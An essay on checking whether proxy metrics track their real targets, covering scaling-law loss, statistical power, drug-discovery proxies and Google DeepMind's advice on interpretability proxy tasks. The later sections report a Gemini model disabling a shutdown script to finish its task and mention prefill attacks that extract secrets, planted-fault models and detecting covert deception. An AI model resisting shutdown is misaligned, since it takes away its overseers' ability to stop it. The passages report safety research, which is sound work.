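Even a perfect forecast of the large model's loss is useful only if lower loss means better performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly enough with falling loss to fit the usual simple formula on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend. Loss can still rank models correctly on a task where performance jumps suddenly, so 39% is not the share of tasks on which loss ranks models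 correctly.

The ranking also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better than models trained on the C4 dataset at the same loss when researchers measured the loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Details of the test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that offered fewer answer choices.

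Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that loss is a good guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. They cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If so, loss can be used to compare optimisers and architectures but not datasets, because changing the dataset changes the relation between loss and ability.

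Even with fixed data, loss may not show which of several closely matched models is best. In *ArchSpace* (2026), every model in one set of training runs ended within 1% of the lowest loss, but the model with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. Noise in the benchmark could explain this, but a team would still have to choose between the model with the lowest loss and the one with the highest score.

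Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well loss predicts accuracy across models that differ in almost every respect. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by accuracy on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy.

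Their alternative uses solutions written by three strong models. The model under test reads each solution, and the researchers record its prediction for the next token at every step. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely choices, and another is how uncertain the model's predictions are. The researchers combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight, to get 80 in total.

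| Ranking method | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on a solution, weighted by the solver's confidence | 0.33 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.78 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

There are 82,160 ways to choose three measures from 80, so some combination would fit 18 models well by luck. The researchers therefore chose three measures using four benchmarks and about 60% of the models, then tested them on the other two benchmarks, where the correlation was 0.78. When they chose using all the scores, the correlation was 0.88, so selection inflated it by about 0.1. The 0.78 may still be slightly too high, because the test ranked all 18 models, including those used to choose the measures.

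The team also applied single measures to the DataDecide models. The best one ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly using models of about 4 million parameters, with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the 1-billion-parameter run. Benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much computation to do as well. But the team picked this measure from the 80 after seeing the results, and no single measure was best in every setting. To choose a measure, a developer would first need some large models with known scores.

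### When small and large runs agree

Small training runs need good tuning to agree with large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, using many random combinations of settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of coming that close at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the researchers could not see a reliable relation between size and loss. With 256, the relation was accurate enough to predict the loss of a larger model.

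As a positive control, they then tested their approach on an old question about architecture, whether a network should rescale its activations before or after each main processing step. The field took nearly three years to settle on rescaling before each step. The researchers reached the same answer using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with the total compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs.

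The extrapolation also depended on what Lourie, Cho and colleagues assumed about minimum loss. When they let each design's curve level off at its own minimum, the extrapolation to sizes beyond those tested favoured rescaling after. When they assumed a shared minimum, rescaling before stayed ahead. In the worked example of datasets A and B, the minimum losses of 2.4 and 2.0 determine which dataset is better at large sizes, and small runs estimate such minimums poorly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues preferred rescaling before because it was easier to tune and did better in the range they had measured.

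Agreement is also more likely when the options differ a lot and the large run resembles the small ones. Two recent papers on mixing sources of training data are encouraging. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a simple formula to 512 mixtures tested on models with 1 million parameters. The formula predicted most of the ranking of new mixtures on models with up to 1 billion parameters, although only 64 mixtures were available at that size. *DecoupleMix* (2026) used 2.5 billion tokens of training to choose mixtures for models that handle images and text. The choice beat the baseline by 1.6 points at that amount, 2.0 at 5 billion tokens and 1.4 at 10 billion.

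The advantage can shrink as the difference in model size grows. *AutoData* (2026) used language models to write rules for selecting data and tested the rules on a small model. The selected data gave a lower loss than the alternatives in networks of 8 to 20 layers, but only about the same loss as the unfiltered default at 24. The selected data still did better on a set of benchmark tasks at 24 layers, so the loss alone would have understated its value. A weak-to-strong method brought no detectable gain when moved from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4, but that move changed the data and the training system as well as the size.

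A developer can allow for some reversals by keeping several options from the small runs. Wang and Kanamori trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with seven different numbers of passes through the specialised text. At each size, they measured how far each option's loss was above the lowest. They then fitted a line to each option's gap against model size, extended it to 520 million parameters, and kept the three options with the smallest predicted gaps.

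On both medical and legal text, the three options chosen from the trend across model sizes included the best of the seven at 520 million parameters. Reusing the winner at 80 million would have been 0.85 nats worse on the medical text and 2.49 worse on the legal text. Keeping the top three at 80 million would have been 0.21 and 0.66 worse, so the trend added information that the 80-million ranking lacked. Including all the small runs, the procedure needs about 66% less computation than training all seven options at 520 million. Predicting a single winner was riskier. On the mathematical and scientific text, a formula fitted to the smaller models chose 4 passes for the 520-million-parameter model, when 8 was better.

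## Checking a proxy against its target while research is under way

Wang and Kanamori knew that their small runs had kept a good option only because they also trained all seven options at the larger size. Few research programmes can afford to measure the target for every method, but most can do it for some. The order of the steps matters, because a team that decides afterwards what counts as failure can usually explain a bad result away:

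1. Write down the target and the result that would show the proxy has failed.
2. Measure the noise in the proxy and the target before comparing methods.
3. Test negative controls, positive controls and strong baselines.
4. Take several methods that differ on the proxy, measure the target or the nearest affordable stand-in for each, and correlate the gains.
5. Repeat the check as scores rise, with fresh held-out tests and a stopping rule.

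### Writing down the target

Stroke research shows how much a proxy can differ from its target without anyone objecting. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, cites a 2007 review that counted at least 883 drugs with some evidence of benefit in animals. Doctors had tried 97 of them on patients, and only two clearly worked. In studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, animals typically received it 10 minutes after the stroke began, while patients received it after five hours. Most animal studies also measured the volume of damaged brain, while the main human trials measured recovery of function. A written target such as "better recovery in patients treated hours after a stroke" might have exposed both differences.

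Such explicit comparison seems rare. Scannell and colleagues mention a review of 28 briefing documents for drugs about to enter their first human trials. Fewer than a third gave a justification for the choice of animal test, and none compared it with the alternatives.

They recommend writing down a proxy's domain of validity, the conditions under which its scores should predict the target. The term comes from physics, where Newton's mechanics works well for a jumping flea but not for an electron. They also prefer numerical forecasts to ratings, because later evidence can contradict a forecast such as "I expect a correlation of 0.7, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 0.8", while a rating of "four out of five" is too vague to check.

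The failure condition needs a number too. Suppose a team developing a coding model wants maintainers to accept at least 2 percentage points more of its patches, and measures a gain of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7, below the 2-point threshold, so the gain is too small to matter. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from −2.4 to 3.4, and the team couldn't tell whether the gain reached 2 points. If the team treated every non-significant gain as a failure, a small enough study could lead it to reject any proxy.

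### Noise, controls and baselines

Running one method several times shows how much its score varies when the method hasn't changed, as repeated runs of autoencoder benchmarks did. Repeated measurements can show the same for the target, which may depend on a few human judges. Noise in either measure lowers the observed correlation between them. If noise makes up 30% of the variance in each, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.7), or 0.56. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) distinguishes this problem, which more measurements can fix, from a proxy that reliably measures the wrong thing.

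Controls are more informative when they resemble the choices a team faces. Scannell and colleagues describe an industry group's draft standard for laboratory models of liver injury. Its positive controls are drugs known to injure the liver, and each negative control is a less toxic drug from the same class. These are much harder to tell apart than a poison and salt water. However, the standard gives little guidance on doses and does not specify how to judge whether the results agree with a drug's known toxicity, which has several definitions. A team can also use a synthetic oracle, like the one that exposed a faulty autoencoder metric, as a control that is better than any existing method.

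Baselines need as much tuning as the new method. Many optimizers looked faster than they were because they were compared with a badly tuned AdamW. Checking the proxy against the target would not have corrected this if the target scores had come from the same badly tuned runs.

### Correlating the gains

In the main check, a team tests methods from across the range of proxy scores on the real target, including some whose scores would normally rule them out. Drug developers can rarely do this, because candidates that fail early tests never reach patients. Machine learning researchers usually can, because testing a low-scoring method on the target harms no one. Whoever judges the results on the target should not know the proxy scores.

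If researchers can't measure the full target, they need to check the proxy against the closest practical substitute, which has to be closer to the target than the proxy is. For a coding benchmark, this might be maintainers' reviews of a few dozen patches. Another automated benchmark would often have the same faults as the first.

The team then correlates each method's gain on the proxy with its gain on the target, a small version of trial-level R² in medicine. If every method shares a baseline, subtracting it doesn't change the correlation. But if the results come from several models or datasets, the team has to measure each gain against the baseline for the same model and dataset. Larger models tend to score higher on both measures, so raw scores pooled across model sizes could correlate strongly even if the better of two methods on the same model never scored higher on the proxy.

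### How many methods to check

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs roughly

n = (2.8 / atanh r)² + 3

methods. Here atanh r is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher. The transformed estimate has approximately normal errors with variance 1/(n − 3), as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance of detection.

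| True correlation | Methods needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

An exact calculation in *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software* also gives 29 for a correlation of 0.5. These numbers apply only when each method is separate evidence, and ten settings of one method provide less evidence than ten different methods. Noise increases the number of methods needed. If it makes a true correlation of 0.8 appear as 0.56, the team needs 23 methods instead of 10. Averaging four runs of each method on both measures would reduce that to 13.

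A programme that has checked its proxy against the target only four times has little evidence of how well the two correlate. The standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√(4 − 3) = 1, so an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from −0.70 to more than 0.99. The team would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value were at least about 0.993. *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a hearing study, reports the same calculation for 12 cases, which lowers the threshold to 0.73.

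METR's comparison of five coding models illustrates the problem. The number of patches that passed the tests has a rank correlation of 0.46 with the time horizon based on maintainers' decisions, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.95, so the proxy could be excellent or harmful. METR still had strong evidence that maintainers rejected many passing patches, because it had dozens of patches from most models. A team can learn more about particular methods by measuring each one more times, but it needs more methods to draw firmer conclusions about the next one.

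Detecting a correlation is also a weak test of a proxy, because a large enough sample will reveal a correlation of only 0.3. Scannell and colleagues point out that distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes hundreds of samples. If two proxies are tried on separate sets of methods, the formula for comparing their correlations gives about 158 methods per proxy.

### Methods far apart and close together

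Choosing methods with widely different proxy scores makes a relation between the proxy and the target easier to detect. If the correlation between the two is 0.3 among a field's leading methods, a check on those alone would need 85 methods. If a team instead picks methods whose proxy scores are three times as spread out, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.69, and about 15 methods are enough.

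But the 0.69 describes the wider set, and getting back to 0.3 among the leaders requires assuming that proxy and target follow the same straight line throughout. Suppose half the methods are poor and half are good, and the two groups' averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures. Even if the proxy is uncorrelated with the target within each group, the overall correlation is 0.8. A team that checked ten such methods would probably report a valid proxy, then use it to choose among the good ones, where it would do no better than chance.

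It is therefore sensible to use some checks on extremes and the rest on close competitors, and to report the results separately. For close competitors, the team can count how often the proxy picks the better of two methods. With ten separate pairs, the proxy must be right at least nine times to beat chance at the 5% level. A proxy that is right 80% of the time would reach nine in only 38% of such tests, so it is usually worth adding more pairs and repeating the target measurements.

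### Repeating the check as scores rise

Checks go out of date because new methods may raise the proxy score in new ways. It makes sense to repeat them as the proxy score improves rather than at fixed dates, such as each time the best score closes another fifth of the gap to a perfect score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score, which represented the real target, rose before it fell, so a single early check would have been reassuring but missed the later decline.

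Each round needs a fresh held-out test, because a test becomes part of development once its result has influenced what the team tries next. A team could prepare five tests at the start, keep them sealed and open one per round. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one, so the team might use a 1% level for each.

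Tracking the correlation between a proxy and its target is a slow way to notice that the proxy has stopped working. If the correlation was 0.8 among the first 15 methods and 0.3 among the latest 15, the difference would still fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Tracking improvement on the target gives an earlier warning. A practical stopping rule is to pause optimisation when the confidence interval for the target improvement from the best method on the proxy lies entirely below the smallest worthwhile amount.

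After stopping, the team can still look for what the high-scoring methods have in common, change the proxy and run the new version through the same checks. Combining several benchmarks may help, as it did in the August study of automated alignment research, but the combination is a new proxy that needs to be validated too.

### Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery

Every target check uses money that could have paid for more proxy runs. Scannell and Bosley studied a similar trade-off in drug research. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became vastly more efficient at making and testing compounds over much the same period. Scannell and Bosley wanted to know what could have cancelled out such large gains.

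Their model gives each candidate drug a proxy score Y and a target value R. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is what Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity. A company develops candidates whose score reaches a threshold y, and a candidate succeeds if its target value reaches another threshold r. The share of developed candidates that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

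If a company tests more candidates, it can raise y and still have some to develop. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good enough for patients, and the company develops only the top one in 10,000 by proxy score. Scannell and colleagues calculate in their later paper that about 5% of the developed candidates succeed if the correlation is 0.4, and 10% if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to reach 10%.

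Extra testing helps least when the proxy is poor. At a correlation of 0.1 with the target, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the success rate only from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise improving a proxy before making it faster. They also found that adding a second test can lower the success rate if it largely duplicates the first and is a worse guide to the target. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70.

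The discovery of antibiotics fits a model by Scannell and colleagues. In the model, the best of 200 compounds, chosen using a proxy with a 0.8 correlation to the real outcome, is more likely to work than the best of 10 million chosen using a proxy with a 0.2 correlation. In 1932, Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing dyes, probably no more than several hundred, in infected mice. Around 2000, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins and found no broad-spectrum drug worth a clinical trial. Scannell and colleagues suggest that binding to these proteins was a poor proxy because many compounds that bind to them cannot accumulate in living bacteria.

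But nobody measured those correlations, and Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that the later screens may also have used less suitable compounds and had a harder goal. Scannell also consults for drug companies and for firms that sell disease models. The central calculation is easy to reproduce, but the claim that weaker proxies explain much of the decline in productivity is still a hypothesis.

A proxy can be better without being more realistic. For years researchers could barely grow the hepatitis C virus in cells, so they had no dependable way to test drugs against it. In 1999 a team created replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves in cells but lack the genes for the virus's outer structure. Replicons left out part of the infection, but they gave a strong, repeatable signal and kept the viral machinery that the drugs attack. They helped researchers develop drugs that now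 cure most patients quickly.

The benefit of a better proxy also depends on how selective the team is. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) model a trial that 39% of candidates pass, whatever the trial's correlation with eventual success. Raising that correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a passing candidate 18% more likely to be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes one only 1.5% more likely. The second gain is small partly because the threshold is lenient. Only about 2.3% of all candidates in this example are profitable, so when 39% pass, no more than about 6% of those that pass can be profitable, even with a perfect test.

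### Splitting a budget

Target checks can show which of several proxies to use, though they do not directly improve any of them. Suppose a team has two proxies with correlations of 0.7 and 0.3 with the target, and doesn't know which is which. Its budget covers 2,000 proxy runs, and one target check uses as much of the budget as 100 proxy runs. The team uses target checks to choose a proxy, then uses the rest of the budget to find the method that scores highest on it.

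| Target checks | Proxy runs left | Chance of choosing the better proxy | Expected lead on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 50% | 1.72 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 65% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 85% | 2.08 |
| 16 | 400 | 92% | 1.99 |

The last column is in standard deviations above the average method, calculated by assuming that the scores are normally distributed and that the errors in the two estimated correlations are independent. In this example, the team does best by spending about half its budget on target checks. Spending the whole budget on measuring the target for 20 methods would give an expected lead of 1.87, less than that split gives.

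Four checks are useful here even though they reveal little about whether either proxy is valid, because choosing between two proxies takes less evidence than validating one. But the checks help only because the proxies differ so much. If their correlations were 0.5 and 0.45, ten checks would lower the expected lead from 1.63 to 1.55. The calculation also assumes that the correlations stay the same during the search. If optimisation can break the link between proxy and target, the team should save some checks for the methods that rank highest at the end.

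### DeepMind's advice on proxy tasks

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind interpretability team, which had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, published advice on choosing research projects. The team had concluded that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. It recommended starting from a distant goal, or "North Star", such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives an objective result. Success on a good proxy task would change their minds about whether they had made progress towards the goal.

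Curiosity-driven projects can begin without a task, but the team wants a time limit. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, though it allows longer when experiments are slow. When the time is up, the researchers should use their findings to do something measurable, even if they choose the task afterwards. If they can't find a suitable task, they may extend the time once.

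The team also advises trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In one of its investigations, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown was the top priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. A similar instruction did not always work on some of OpenAI's coding models, so the explanation for one model may not hold for another.

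Critics have objected that the team's advice does not say how to notice when a proxy task has drifted from the goal. The team does warn about Goodhart's law, and it tells researchers to keep asking how the task could diverge from the goal, to test on different data and to replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. But it doesn't say when to do this, who should do it or what result should count as drift. Target checks with a failure condition fill only part of that gap, because many of the team's goals concern future systems, for which nobody can yet measure the target.

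Another objection is that the approach discourages basic science. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and a two-week limit might have stopped them. The team replies that this might be true, and that its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs. It wants some researchers to keep doing such work but thinks interpretability already has too much of it, because it appeals to the people who enter the field. When researchers reach the time limit, they decide deliberately whether to go on. An Anthropic team that the DeepMind researchers admire instead explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm what it finds.

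The evidence doesn't settle this dispute. The team's disappointment with autoencoders supports choosing a better proxy more than banning open-ended research, because reconstruction error was itself a measurable proxy.

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the approach mixes two separate measures of success, understanding a model and improving a metric. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than prompting it, yet they have to compete on the same metric. Over time, yogesh expects projects to survive or end based on their scores, even when a lower-scoring method has taught researchers more. One example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to translate activations into text. Anthropic warns that the text may describe things the activations do not contain, so the method could perform well on a task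 and still mislead anyone who read its output as an explanation.

The DeepMind team partly anticipates this objection, since its advice allows proxy tasks that test understanding. A researcher can predict how a model will respond to a change and check the prediction, or try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. A false explanation should fail some of these tests. But yogesh has a point about the choice of baseline. If the goal is to understand a mechanism, losing to a prompt on a detection task is weak evidence that a method failed.

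### Targets that do not exist yet

Safety researchers often care most about models that don't exist yet. As imperfect substitutes, they can study natural problems in current models or create a planted-fault model with a property they expect in future ones. For example, prefilling the start of an answer can get current models to reveal secrets, but a more capable model may detect the prefill. A researcher could train a current model to detect it, then compare prefilling with other methods on that model. The result may be a better guide to future models than the same comparison on an ordinary model.

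The DeepMind team accepts planted-fault models for narrow questions like this. It is more sceptical of exploring them freely, because a surprising result may come from the way researchers planted the fault. Where a current model already has the property, the team prefers to study that model. It also suggests restricting researchers to imitate future conditions. For example, they could simulate a model whose answers are too advanced for people to judge by agreeing not to read a current model's answers and showing them only to a weaker model.

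New model releases provide some evidence of whether a ranking of methods will hold for later models. A team can rank its methods on this year's models, record the ranking and test it on next year's. It can also run this test on past models, ranking the methods without using later results, to see how quickly predictions get worse with each generation. If a ranking barely holds from one generation to the next, there is little reason to trust it three generations ahead.

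Even this evidence accumulates slowly. Testing ten methods on each of four model generations produces 40 results but covers only three changes of generation, and a new training technique may affect all ten methods at once. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, but acknowledges that a very different kind of system would make almost all current experiments less relevant. Sometimes the target is too vague to choose a proxy for. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in such reasoning extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively now because it knows so little about what those models will look like.
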